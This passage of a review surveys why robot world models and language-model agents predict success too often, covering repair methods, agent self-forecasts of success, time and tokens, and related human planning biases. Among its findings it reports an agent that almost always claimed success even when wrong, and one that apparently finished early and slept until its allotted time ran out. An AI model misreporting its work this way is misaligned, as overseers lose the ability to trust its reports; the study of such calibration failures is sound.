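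Their repair method, CureWM, starts with a successful demonstration and alters only the actions from some point onwards. The researchers run versions altered at several strengths, label each by its actual result, and continue training the model on both the failures and the successes. They changed neither the network's design nor its training objective, so any improvement had to come from the data. In this case they added 242 failures and 580 successes to the 2,000 recordings in the official training set.

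They then tested the model on 484 failures and 1,196 successes held out from this extra training. In the table, "before" means a model that had the same amount of further training on the official data alone.

| Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Failing actions with a value above 0.5 | 79.5% | 30.2% |
| Average value of failing actions | 0.602 | 0.300 |
| Average value of their successful counterparts | 0.605 | 0.582 |
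| AUROC | 0.495 | 0.743 |
| Successful actions with a value of 0.5 or less | 31.0% | 38.0% |

Before the repair, failing and successful actions had almost the same average value, and the AUROC of 0.495 means that the model ranked a success above a failure no more often than chance would. The repair halved the values of failing actions and hardly changed those of successful ones. Xu and colleagues repeated the extra training to produce four repaired models. These models scored 30 to 43 percent of failures as successes, with an average of 38 percent, so the model in the table is the best of the four.

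The repair also increased false alarms, which are successful actions that the model predicts will fail. Most of the increase came from movements with a tilted wrist, where false alarms rose from 35 to 68 percent. The model had learned to associate a tilted wrist with failure, but often could not tell a harmless tilt from a harmful one. It became much better at separating failures from successes for weak grips and early releases, with few extra false alarms. It did not improve on unsteady contact.

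Most of the test scenes were not new to the model, since only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations absent from the official training data. On those 53, optimism was only 28 percent before the repair and fell to 11 percent after it. The model may have been most optimistic about scenes in which it had already learned that the task succeeds. But the 53 failures come from only three demonstrations, so they may have been easier to recognise.

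### Why adding more failures may not be enough

The official training set contained 300 failed attempts, yet the model scored about 80 percent of failing actions as successes. Repeating those failures more often during training lowered that figure only to 78 percent. This fits the proof, since a failure in one situation does not show what another action would have done there.

Xu and colleagues tested this more directly. They collected 140 new failures by running the robot's own policy on the tasks, and compared them with 140 failures made by altering demonstrations. Both training sets had the same number of failures per task and the same successful examples, and both were used for the same amount of training. With the policy's own failures, optimism fell from 79 to 67 percent, but the model's values fell almost as much for successful actions as for failing ones, and the gap between the two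 was only 0.014. With altered demonstrations, optimism fell to 47 percent and the gap reached 0.124.

The comparison somewhat favours altered demonstrations, because Xu and colleagues also made the test failures by altering demonstrations. The two kinds of failure also differed in type and timing. The result therefore supports using paired actions, but does not prove that the shared starting point caused the difference.

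### A pessimistic model is not a repaired one

Results on LIBERO-10, one part of LIBERO, show that a low rate of false success predictions can be misleading. Before the repair, the model scored only 2.5 percent of failing actions as successes, but it also scored more than 99 percent of successful actions as failures. After the repair, optimism was still 2.5 percent, false alarms were 99.4 percent and the AUROC was 0.493. The model gave almost every action a low value, so a planner could not use those values to choose between actions.

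The cut-off of 0.5 may explain some of this. The model's values are discounted, and the tasks in LIBERO-10 are long. The researchers used a discount factor of 0.99, so a certain success more than 69 steps away is worth less than 0.5. A lower cut-off could reduce the false alarms, but it could not improve the AUROC, which depends only on whether successes score higher than failures.

In another test, Xu and colleagues deliberately labelled all the altered actions as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. This produced a lower rate of optimism on the failures used in training than the correct labels did, 10 percent compared with 17 percent. However, the average value of successful actions in that training set fell to 0.147, and the mislabelled model was more optimistic on new examples than the properly repaired one, at 58 percent compared with 30 percent. An evaluation based only on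 optimism about the training failures would therefore have favoured the mislabelled model.

### Tests on a real robot arm

Xu and colleagues also repaired Ctrl-World, a video-prediction model, for a real robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down elsewhere. They counted a prediction as optimistic if its final image was closer to a recording of the successful action than to one of the failed action, as measured by an image-comparison network. Over two rounds of tests with 30 failing actions in total, a model trained only on successes made optimistic predictions for 27, while the repaired model did so for 10.

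Three people judged some of the first-round predictions from the repaired model and from an earlier version that had learned the scene from successful demonstrations. They did not know which model had made each video. By majority vote, 8 of the earlier version's 15 predictions for failing actions showed success, compared with none of the repaired model's. The automatic measure had counted 13 and 6, so it exaggerated the bias, but both counts showed a clear improvement. The judges also found that all five of the repaired model's predictions for successful actions showed success. There was therefore no sign that the repair had merely made the model predict failure more often whatever the action, although five videos are very few.

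The improvement did not carry over to a different task. After the researchers repaired the model on cups and adapted it to picking up cubes, it did no better on failed cube grasps than a model without the repair, though training on failed cube grasps did help.

Better predictions did not lead to better actions. In a simulated kitchen, training Cosmos Policy on failed grasps to correct its predictions reduced its success at opening a drawer from 28 of 30 attempts to 17. Longer training brought this back to 26. The same network predicts outcomes and chooses actions, so training it on failures can also teach it to perform them. Having the robot compare several candidate actions and pick the one with the highest predicted value brought no reliable benefit. False success predictions should harm this procedure most, so it remains unclear how much correcting them would help a planner.

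### Robots that look better in simulation than they are

Developers also use world models to estimate how often a robot's policy succeeds, because real trials are slow and expensive. False success predictions inflate these estimates, especially for the worst policies, because they fail most often. Suppose a world model shows 20 percent of failures as successes and makes no other errors. A policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time would appear to succeed 28 percent of the time, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time would appear to succeed 92 percent.

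In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this inflation for Ctrl-World and their own model, also called DreamTrue. Four robot policies attempted two-armed tasks 240 times in a physics simulator, succeeding 96 times and failing 144 times. Each world model then generated videos from the same actions, and people judged whether the videos showed success.

Ctrl-World showed 26 of the 144 failures as successes and overestimated the success rate by 5.4 percentage points. DreamTrue showed 12 as successes and overestimated the rate by 0.4 points. Its overestimate was small partly because it also showed 11 of the 96 successes as failures, which offset most of the false successes. Its estimates for individual combinations of policy, task and setting were wrong by an average of 7.1 points, compared with 12.9 for Ctrl-World.

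Li and colleagues trained DreamTrue partly on altered actions but, unlike Xu and colleagues, did not carry those actions out. They trained a second model on human judgements of what looks wrong in a video, such as an object that rises after the gripper has missed it, and used that model's scores to correct the world model. In tests with 160 altered actions, the share of videos with a faulty interaction fell from 48 to 6 percent.

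This method needs no new robot trials, but it can only penalise errors that are visible. If the world model wrongly shows the gripper making contact, the lift that follows may look natural. The comparison with Ctrl-World also does not show how much this training contributed, because the two models differ in other ways and Li and colleagues did not estimate policy success rates with an uncorrected version of DreamTrue.

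Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *ProWorld*, did compare versions of one model with and without extra failures. They replayed successful grasps in a simulator with the arm slightly out of position, kept the cases where the object stayed down, and made these 10 percent of the final training data. They then estimated the success rates of three policies on four tasks, and compared the estimates with trials on a real robot. Without the failures, the best-fitting line between the real success rate x and the estimate y, both in percent, was

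y = 0.76x + 18.4

With the failures, it was

y = 0.82x + 10.5

For a policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time, the estimate falls from 26 to about 19 percent. For one that succeeds 80 percent of the time, both versions' estimates are slightly too low, at 79 and 76 percent. The extra failures reduced the overestimation where it was worst but did not eliminate it.

The evidence is limited because Wang and colleagues had only 12 combinations of policy and task, with about 17 real trials for each. Adding the extra failures raised the correlation between real and estimated rates only from 0.93 to 0.95. As with the thesis students' forecasts, a high correlation can coexist with a large bias. Such a bias might not mislead a developer choosing between two policies, but it could mislead one deciding whether a policy is safe enough to use.

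### Language models that simulate web pages, tools and users

A language model could make the same mistake in words. If asked what happens after an agent submits a web form with a required field blank, it might describe a confirmation page when the real site would show an error. When simulating a tool, it might invent a plausible result for a request the real tool would reject. When playing a customer, it might accept an offer most customers would refuse.

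Chen and Chen's household-game experiment does not show whether the models wrongly predict success more often than failure. The false prediction at the rubbish bin was a single case, and the overall figures show only that true outcomes helped the agents far more than the models' simulations did. A simulator that wrongly predicted failure half the time could produce the same result.

The robot results also leave open whether language models overpredict success, because language models learn from different data. Tutorials and records of completed tasks mostly describe steps that work, which could bias language models toward predicting success, as in robot models. But people also write a lot about failure. Programmers post error messages, for example, so a model might predict errors well for computer commands but poorly for online shopping. If developers trained the underlying model to be helpful,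 that could also make simulated customers too agreeable.

The paired-action test would work here too. A researcher could save the state of a computer, run a command that works, restore the saved state, and run a similar command that fails. Comparing the model's predictions with the results would show how often it predicts success for commands that fail and failure for commands that work. This is much easier than resetting a table of objects for a robot, and the same pairs could serve as training data. The test would be harder to apply to simulated users, because nobody can return a real customer to the same state of mind and try a different reply.

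### The same error as human optimism, with a different cause

The students who planned too optimistically had useful records of past delays but disregarded them. The robot model in Xu and colleagues' experiment also had failures in its training data and still predicted success when actions failed. But those failures were not paired with successes from the same starting point, so they contained little information about how the action affected the outcome.

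Wanting a good result also seems to make people more optimistic, as with the taxpayers who expected a refund. The video models have no comparable incentive, because their basic training rewards them for matching recordings whether or not the robot succeeds. They also aren't biased towards their own plans. Ctrl-World overestimated policies that other teams had built, whereas observers in the tutorial study were too pessimistic about other people.

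Treating the most likely story as a forecast could mislead machines as well as people, but it cannot explain the LIBERO results, because the model there scored each action instead of generating a single story about it. Before the repair, its average scores for failing and successful actions were almost identical.

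## What language-model agents predict about their own success, time and cost

An agent built on a language model can predict whether it will complete a task, how long it will work and how much it will spend. People usually combine these predictions. A student who expects to hand in an essay by Tuesday expects to finish it without much delay. But an agent can stop quickly without succeeding, for example after six minutes with a program that does not work. Developers often measure an agent's cost in *tokens*, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. An agent is too optimistic if it overestimates its chance of success or underestimates the time or tokens it will use.

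In most experiments, the agent gives just a number as its prediction. Researchers can't tell from that number whether the model imagined the work step by step or judged the task by its description, so a wrong prediction is only indirect evidence about simulation.

### Predicting success on software tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three leading models of early 2026 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software projects. One copy of each model did the work, and a separate copy, which could read the project's files but not run code, estimated the chance of success. It gave one estimate before the work began and another after reading the finished *patch*, the proposed change to the code. In a third version, it had to search the patch for bugs before estimating.

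| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after reading the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after searching for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after reading the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after searching for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

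Without the bug search, every model's average prediction was at least twice its actual success rate. The models also had little ability to tell which tasks they would succeed at. For predictions made before starting work, Opus 4.5 had the highest AUROC, 0.64, but its 95 percent confidence interval (0.49 to 0.78) includes chance, which is 0.5.

Reading the patch seemed to make all three models slightly worse at telling successes from failures, although with only 100 tasks this could be chance. For example, one task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the task was attempted, the estimating copy gave a 45 percent chance of success, because the change depended on the exact name of a setting that it could not look up. After reading a patch that looked sensible, the estimating copy gave 82 percent, but the patch failed.

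Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents to estimate their chances of success a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task. Average confidence fell from 67 to 63 to 47 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex, and from 58 to 37 to 17 percent for Opus 4.5. But it fell about as much on tasks that later succeeded as on tasks that failed, and for Opus 4.5 it fell slightly more on the successes. At the last check, Opus 4.5's average confidence was 10 points below its actual success rate, and its estimates separated successes from failures hardly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. An agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped would therefore be about as likely to abandon a task it would have completed as one it would have failed. Gemini 3 Pro may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first check to 0.64 at the last.

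In a smaller test with a sample of 25, models overestimated both their own patches and each other's, so favouring their own work does not fully explain the bias. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

### Searching for bugs or correcting the numbers

If an agent predicts success 73 percent of the time and succeeds 35 percent of the time, a developer can correct its predictions without asking it anything new. *Recalibration* uses past results to convert each stated probability q into a corrected one, q′. A common formula is

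q′ = σ(a · logit(q) + b)

where logit(q) is the logarithm of the odds, log(q / (1 − q)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. The developer chooses a and b to fit the record. With a = 1 and b = −1.6, for example, 73 percent becomes 35 percent and 95 percent becomes 79 percent. As long as a is positive, the predictions stay in the same order, so recalibration cannot improve the AUROC.

The bug search lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions by almost the same amount on patches that failed (12 points) as on patches that worked (11 points), so it did little that recalibration could not do. Kaddour and colleagues measured the effect with the *expected calibration error*, which groups predictions of similar confidence and averages the gap between stated confidence and actual success across the groups. The bug search removed only part of the excess confidence, reducing this error from 0.42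 to 0.30, while recalibrating the ordinary predictions reduced it to 0.01.

A low calibration error does not make predictions useful, since a model that succeeds on about 35 percent of tasks could score close to zero by giving every task a 35 percent chance. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from autumn 2026 as agents in simulated homes. After each action, the agent reported whether it had made progress and how sure it was. The confidence of Gemini 3.8 Flash barely separated its correct reports from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53. Recalibration made its confidence so uniform that every report fell into the same group, and the calibration error dropped to 0.0003. Recalibration also reduced the error for the other seven models, on tasks held out from the fitting.

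For Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5, the bug search seemed to add information, because it lowered their predictions more for failing patches (18 points for Gemini, 16 for Opus) than for working ones (5 and 8 points). One patch, which added a single line, received an 85 percent chance of success in an ordinary review. It received 25 percent in the bug search, which found that another part of the program would still leave out the new information. The patch failed. A formula for adjusting the ordinary review's scores could not have separated this patch from others that scored 85 percent.

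These differences are uncertain because only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Opus's worked. If the bug search lowered confidence equally on good and bad patches, differences at least this large would still appear in about 18 percent of such experiments for Gemini and 9 percent for Opus. The search cost about 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review. A developer with a record of past results could combine both methods by recalibrating the predictions made after a bug search.

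### Newer models and other kinds of task

Overconfidence also appears in models released later in 2026, but its size varies widely. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, a large model whose weights anyone can download, overestimated its success by 13 and 15 points. The much smaller Tmax-9B overestimated by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B, also small, by 38 and 41. Each model attempted every task up to 32 times, so luck on a single attempt affects these results less than the SWE-bench Pro results.

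On one of these tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of success at 88 percent. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen's estimate may have reflected how hard the task looked rather than what Qwen could do. Its estimate was more accurate on another task, where it predicted 18 percent and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96 percent and succeeded 29 times.

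The agents in simulated homes, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, generally expected near-complete success before they started. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, but still overestimated what they had achieved after they stopped. These revisions were informative, unlike the falling confidence of the coding models. The agents rarely changed a forecast from one report to the next, but when they did, the forecast's accuracy rose by 36 to 59 points on average, depending on the model. Their confidence before the work had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87. This measures how well confidence predicted whether an agent's list of the requirements it would meet was exactly right, so it is not directly comparable with the SWE-bench Pro scores.

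*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that average confidence halfway through other long tasks was 77 percent, although only 31 percent of attempts succeeded. Its web research tests used three methods of asking Qwen3.5-122B for its confidence. All three predicted the outcome poorly early on and much better near the end.

The way tasks are chosen can widen the gap between predicted and actual success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of solving. On the 87 that proved suitable, it predicted 62 percent success on average but solved nine, or 10 percent. Because the model listed only problems it rated highly, the list would contain many it had overrated, even if its estimates were right on average across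 all open problems. Its estimates were still useful for ranking the problems, since it solved 4 of the 17 to which it had given at least a 75 percent chance and 5 of the other 70.

Whether an agent overestimates or underestimates its own performance depends on the model. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch and then estimated their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed 20 points too high on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its scores. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points.

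### Underestimating cost

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can predict how much of a resource they will need. It covered GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require several searches, software repairs, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and space. The researchers recorded complete runs, then replayed each one. At every step of the replay, they asked the same model for lower and upper bounds on what it would still use, or for a warning that it could not finish within the budget. They did not ask during the original run because the questions would have used tokens and so changed the run's resource use.

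A predicted range is an optimistic miss if all of it lies below what the agent actually used, and a cautious miss if all of it lies above. Optimistic misses outnumbered cautious ones in all 20 combinations of model and setting, at every stage of the work. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 came closest to an even balance of the two.

The models also predicted failure late. In runs that eventually failed, after using 60 percent of the budget, they still predicted more than 70 percent of the time that they could finish. This share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Even so, stopping each run at the first warning of failure would have saved between 28 and 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

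Coding agents also underestimate how many tokens they will use. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found this for every model it tested, with only a weak to moderate correlation between predicted and actual use. Most of the cost came from tokens the agents read rather than wrote. Agents typically reread the task history at each step, and they may leave this out of their estimates.

A model can underestimate its token use without being biased towards optimism. In the same study, most runs used a moderate number of tokens and a few used far more. With this kind of skew, a model that correctly predicts the most common token count will usually guess too low in more than half of runs, as with skewed delays in people's plans. The counts of optimistic and cautious misses in *BAGEN* cannot rule out this explanation.

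### Overestimating time

By contrast, models more often overestimate how long a task will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how long they would take on 68 short tasks, such as writing a poem or a small program, and then timed them. On average, GPT-5 overestimated by a factor of 7.0 and the older GPT-4o by a factor of 4.4. They often predicted minutes for work that took seconds. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, tended to underestimate, with median predictions of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration.

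GPT-5's time estimates became more accurate when it reasoned for longer. Its median overestimate fell from 7.8 times at the lowest reasoning effort to 3.8 times at the highest. Garikaparthi attributes this to the longer runtime, which happened to be closer to the time a person might need.

*AgentTime* covers newer models and longer work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each model how many minutes it would need for each of 222 tasks, which ranged from exam questions to research projects that can last hours. In a separate session, the model did the task with no time limit and stopped on its own.

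| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median time taken | 13 min | 6 min | 10 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 83% | 66% |
| Average forecast ÷ time taken | 1.3 | about 3 | 1.4 |
| Typical error in either direction | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |

In the row for the average ratio, a forecast of twice the true time cancels one of half the true time, while the last row counts both as errors of a factor of two. Fable 5.1 and Astra had only a mild bias towards long forecasts, but their individual forecasts were still poor. Their mild bias does not show that newer models have become better at predicting time, because they worked for minutes rather than seconds, and a guess on a human timescale would be closer to the true time anyway.

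Agents that forecast badly may still work for about as long as a user asks. When users told Astra how long to work and it had access to a clock, it typically missed the target by a factor of only 1.18. But in 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers could classify, it appeared to finish early and then slept until the time was up.

### How an agent can overestimate both success and time

Suppose an agent gives itself an 80 percent chance of repairing a fault and expects to work for 15 minutes, but stops after 6 minutes with a patch that has a 22 percent chance of working. It has overestimated both its chance of success and how long it would work. These errors can occur together because *AgentTime* measures the time until the agent stops, whether or not the result is right. Overconfidence can cause the error about time, since an agent that wrongly believes it has finished will stop sooner.

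Studies of the planning fallacy measure when people finish a task, so the measured time includes delays they didn't foresee. If the agent had to keep trying until a patch worked, and each 6-minute attempt had an independent 22 percent chance of working, it would need about 27 minutes on average (6 ÷ 0.22). Its 15-minute forecast would be too long for one attempt but too short for a working patch. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so success could take much longer. Whether agents appear to share the planning fallacy therefore depends partly on whether the experimenter times one attempt or all the attempts up to a working patch.

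Agents also avoid most of the interruptions and postponements that delay people, so their runtime is more like people's performance time, which the origami beginners also overestimated.

An agent can overestimate how long a task will take while underestimating how many tokens it will use. Fable 5.1 writes about 80 tokens per second. If it expects to write 15,000 tokens in 15 minutes but writes 30,000, it will need a little over 6 minutes, plus any time spent waiting for tools.

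### Possible causes

The errors about time may come from human-written text, which contains many statements about how long people take, whereas a model's speed depends on hardware and settings that are not in its prompt. GPT-5 seemed to judge duration by difficulty. When Garikaparthi gave it 11 pairs of tasks in which the harder-looking one was quicker, it picked the slower task only twice. Newer models seem to adjust for their own speed, but not by enough. In an early *AgentTime* experiment, Fable 5 predicted that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as it would, and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted about three times as long.

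Training text explains the errors about success less well. Accounts of finished projects might make success seem normal, but none of these experiments varied a model's training text.

Training rewards might explain why agents overrate their finished work. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that operated business software by writing code. It almost always reported success, even when its solution was wrong. Faulty code produced error messages, but poor business decisions usually did not. The paper suggests that training on programming tasks, where tests and error messages are plentiful, teaches agents to treat a task as complete once the code runs. This explanation fits the 82 percent estimate for the plausible browser patch better than it fits Gemini's 99 percent estimate, which was made before any work had begun. Nor do rewards make every model optimistic, since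 Opus 5 underrated itself.

Unlike the students who missed their deadlines, an agent often starts a task with no record of its past results. Much of the text about language models in its training data also describes older models. A model has more evidence to use when it forecasts an election, because the results of many earlier elections are published.

Even a little feedback may improve a model's time estimates. After Garikaparthi told GPT-5 how far it had overestimated its time on one task, its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times. But the tasks before and after the feedback were different, which may explain some of the improvement.

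Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, provided far more feedback by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, on the results of its attempts. At each step the agent stated its confidence c that it would eventually succeed, and part of its reward was

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the average of this reward is

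1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

Only the last term depends on c, so the agent maximizes its expected reward by stating the true chance. On recorded attempts at online shopping tasks, this training raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.86, compared with 0.56 for training without the confidence reward. In live household tasks, several versions of the method reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12.

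The trained agent mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail, and was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. It had therefore learned something like the outside view. Such learning can also be narrow. When Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict their costs on one kind of task, the models kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score on another kind.

Feedback could correct an agent's predictions regardless of what caused the errors, so an improvement after feedback does not show that a lack of feedback caused them. Researchers could test the causes more directly by training copies of one model on different texts and with different rewards, then comparing the copies' predictions before any receive feedback.

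## Which possible futures are left out

A planner can't follow every branch, so its forecast depends on which futures it considers. Eight choices between two moves produce 256 sequences, and a chess player has about thirty moves available at each turn. The traveller who has to catch a train might picture the bus in light and heavy traffic, but never picture it breaking down.

*Pruning* means dropping a branch from a plan search, together with everything that could follow it. Some pruning is harmless. Alpha–beta search, long used in chess programs, drops a branch only after proving that it cannot change the choice. If one move keeps the game level and another lets the opponent take a queen for nothing, the program doesn't need to examine the opponent's other replies to the second move. People and many programs that use neural networks prune without such a proof, so they sometimes drop a branch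 they needed.

### People stop looking past a large loss

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, studied which branches people drop. Their 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two keys always led to the same two other boxes, and each move won or lost a fixed sum. After learning the layout, the volunteers started from a random box and tried to earn as much as they could in a set number of moves, from two to eight.

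The small wins and losses were 20 pence. The largest win was £1.40, and some routes to it went through a large loss, which was £1.40 for one group of volunteers, £1 for another and 70 pence for a third. In the £1.40 group, an equally good route always avoided the large loss, so people gave up nothing by ignoring what came after it. In the other two groups, the best route sometimes went through the large loss, and ignoring what came after it then cost people money.

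Huys and colleagues fitted several models to the choices. In the central one, a person adds up a route move by move, but may stop at any point and count the rest as zero:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − k) × max Q(s′, a′)

Q is the value the person gives to move a from box s, r is what that move wins or loses, and s′ is the next box. The last term is the value of the best move from s′. The chance of stopping, k, has one value after a large loss and another after any other move.

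Suppose a route loses 70 pence and then wins £1.40, for an overall gain of 70 pence. If k is 0.6 after the loss, which is close to later estimates, the person values the route at −70 + 0.4 × 140 = −14 pence. They would therefore prefer a route that gains only 20 pence.

Forty of the 46 people had a higher estimated chance of stopping after a large loss than after other moves. This chance did not differ reliably between the three groups, although stopping cost the 70-pence group the most. Huys and colleagues concluded that a large loss triggers pruning as a reflex, much as pigeons keep pecking a light that signals food even when each peck cancels the food.

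People might instead consider a whole route but dislike losses more than they like equal gains (*loss aversion*). To test this, the researchers fitted models that weighted each win and loss separately. In these models, the large loss counted about 1.4 times as much as the large win, but adding pruning still improved the fit. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers inferred from people's choices where they had stopped thinking. People also did not always stop thinking ahead at a large loss. They often accepted a 70-pence loss at the start of a short sequence, but tended to avoid the same loss when it came later in a longer one.

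In *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022) repeated the task with 30 depressed people who were not taking antidepressants and 31 healthy people. Both groups pruned about equally after large losses, and pruning did not vary with the severity of depression. The first experiment had linked pruning to mild depressive symptoms in healthy people, but a later study did not replicate the link.

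The replication used only the £1.40 loss, so it did not retest whether people prune when it costs them money. In its best-fitting model, the large win counted about three times as much as the large loss, whereas in the first experiment the loss had counted for more. The task may therefore not separate pruning cleanly from people's attitudes to risk.

This kind of pruning makes a planner too pessimistic about a route, because it leaves out gains that would have made up for the loss. The students who expected to finish their essays early were instead too optimistic, because they left out obstacles.

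### Rare outcomes that people learn about, read about or imagine

A planner can also fail to consider an outcome at all. Whether people consider an outcome depends partly on how they learned about it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had 100 students choose between gambles. Half read the odds. The others could click two buttons, one for each gamble, as often as they liked to see sample results, and then chose one to play for money. One problem offered a sure 3 points or a 10 percent chance of 32. Of the students who read the odds, 48 percent chose the 10 percent chance, compared with 20 percent of those who clicked.

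The students who clicked usually stopped early, after a median of 15 draws across both buttons. In this problem, 18 of the 25 never saw the 32. Across all six problems, 78 percent saw the rare result less often than its odds implied. Recent draws also seemed to influence choices more. The average results from the second half of a student's draws predicted 75 percent of the choices, compared with 59 percent for the first half. A rare result therefore tends to have less influence, because it is unlikely to be among the last few draws.

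Later experiments found the same neglect in people who had seen the rare result as often as expected, so small samples do not fully explain it. People overestimated the result's probability when asked for it, yet they chose as if the result were less likely than it was.

People neglect extreme results less, at least in part because they remember them better. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people neglected a rare result less when it was also the best or worst on offer, although rarity still had a larger effect than extremeness.

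Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that a planner with little time should think of extreme outcomes more often than they happen. If people imagined each outcome only as often as it would occur, they would have to imagine 51 games of Russian roulette to refuse to play at least 99.99 percent of the time. They would have to imagine almost 700,000 futures to have an even chance of considering a one-in-a-million disaster.

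Lieder and colleagues propose *utility-weighted sampling* instead. In its ideal form, a person imagines outcome o with a probability proportional to

p(o) × |u(o) − E[u]|

where p(o) is the outcome's real probability, u(o) is its value to the person, and E[u] is the average value of the action. The person then gives the extreme outcomes less weight when averaging, which partly corrects for having imagined them too often.

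If an action has only two possible outcomes, this formula gives each a probability of one half, however rare one of them is. Someone who imagined five games of Russian roulette would then leave out the fatal shot only 3 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent if they imagined it as often as it occurs. But the formula uses the action's average value, which is what the person is trying to find out, so they would have to approximate it, perhaps from past experience.

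Spicer, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with about 100 people in *Generated outcomes in risky choice reveal biased sampling and sequential dependencies*. For each of eight pairs of gambles, participants read the odds, spent two minutes imagining drawing balls marked with sums of money from two jars and typing the results, and then chose a gamble.

Overall, people typed rare results too often and common ones not often enough. Based on the best-fit lines for the two experiments, a result with a 1 percent chance would make up roughly 7 percent of the answers in one and 11 percent in the other. A result with an 80 percent chance would make up 70 percent and 66 percent, respectively. But people's first answers matched the stated odds on average.

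Spicer and colleagues found that the size of a prize made no detectable difference after controlling for its probability, and they count this as evidence against utility-weighted sampling. However, six of the eight risky gambles had only two possible outcomes, and for these the ideal formula predicts an even split regardless of the prizes. The gambles may also have lacked outcomes extreme enough to produce the effect.

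These results suggest that people who stop after imagining one or two outcomes will usually leave out a rare one, while those who continue will give it too much weight. But typed answers may not match what people think privately. People normally make such choices in about ten seconds, and typing for two minutes may have affected the decision. In the second experiment, people took more risks after the exercise than before it.

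### Objects and details missing from the imagined scene

People can also imagine the right event but leave out something that affects it. In *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022) showed 60 people short animations in which a ball falls towards a hole in the grass while a cannonball flies towards the ball. The animations stopped before any collision, and people judged what would happen next.

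In some scenes, people judged it more likely that the cannonball would hit the ball *and* the ball would land on the grass than that the ball would land on the grass at all. This cannot be right, because the ball lands on the grass whenever both events happen. Bass and colleagues suggest that people sometimes leave the cannonball out of their simulation if the question does not mention it.

For example, suppose the ball is above the hole and the cannonball has a 90 percent chance of hitting it. A hit sends the ball onto the grass 90 percent of the time, while a miss leaves it only a 5 percent chance of landing there. The true chance that the ball ends up on the grass is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 82 percent. If people left out the cannonball 13 percent of the time, their average answer would be

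0.87 × 0.815 + 0.13 × 0.05 ≈ 0.72

When a question mentions the hit, they include the cannonball, so they would estimate an 81 percent chance of a hit followed by a landing on the grass.

The 13 percent figure best fit the answers of the group as a whole. It could mean that a few people always left out the cannonball or that everyone did so occasionally. With this single adjustable number, the model predicted the size of the error in different scenes well, with a correlation of 0.91. People also made the error in some scenes where the model predicted little or none, so other causes probably contribute.

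The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson argued in 2007 that people leave out much of what the future will contain when they imagine it. In their account, people build an imagined event from atypical memories, keep only its essential features, mostly picture its opening moments, and neglect the circumstances in which it will happen. *Re-conceptualizing free will for the 21st century* gives the example of someone who looks forward to an amusement park and thinks of the roller coaster and the ice cream but forgets the long queues. A person who planned the day this way would allow too little time.

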